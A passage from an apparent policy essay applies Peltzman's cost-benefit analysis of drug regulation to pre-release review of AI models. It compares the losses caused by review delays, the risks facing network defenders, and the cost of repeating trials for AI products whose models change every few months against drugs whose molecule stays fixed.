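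Peltzman's central point also applies to AI. If a regulator holds back a model that finds software flaws, some hospitals may suffer break-ins that the model would have prevented, and nobody will know which ones. To decide fairly, the regulator has to count both those hospitals and the ones that attackers would have broken into with the model's help.

His numbers do not apply to AI, partly because AI users usually have a close substitute. An epileptic who couldn't get valproate in 1975 might have had no good alternative, whereas someone waiting for a new AI model can use the previous one, which may be only months old. If every model had to wait three months and developers kept working at the same pace, the public would stay three months behind. Each wait would deprive users of the new model's improvements for three months, which is a small loss for someone writing emails.

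Delay could do great harm to people defending computer networks. AISI found that the best downloadable model for cyberattacks trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. If reviews took longer than that, defenders who obeyed the law could be using models no better than the ones attackers had downloaded. That is a good reason to keep reviews short, or to let vetted defenders use a model during its review.

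Peltzman also worried that the cost of proof would stop companies from developing new drugs. For AI, this is a bigger threat to small apps than to the largest models. Hazard tests costing $5 million would add 5% to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train, which is unlikely to deter its developer. Sales lost during the review might cost the developer much more than the tests.

The biggest difference between drugs and AI products is how long the evidence lasts. A drug's molecule stays the same, so a company can rely on one trial for decades. If a $2 million trial supports a drug that sells for 20 years, it costs $100,000 per year of sales. If a company has to repeat the same trial for an AI product whose model changes every six months, it pays $4 million per year. Efficacy rules therefore cost AI developers much less when they can quickly rerun the same test on each new version,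 and when the parts that matter most don't change with the model. UpDoc's maker, for example, could replace the language model that talks to patients and keep most of its evidence about insulin doses, because a separate, fixed algorithm calculates them.
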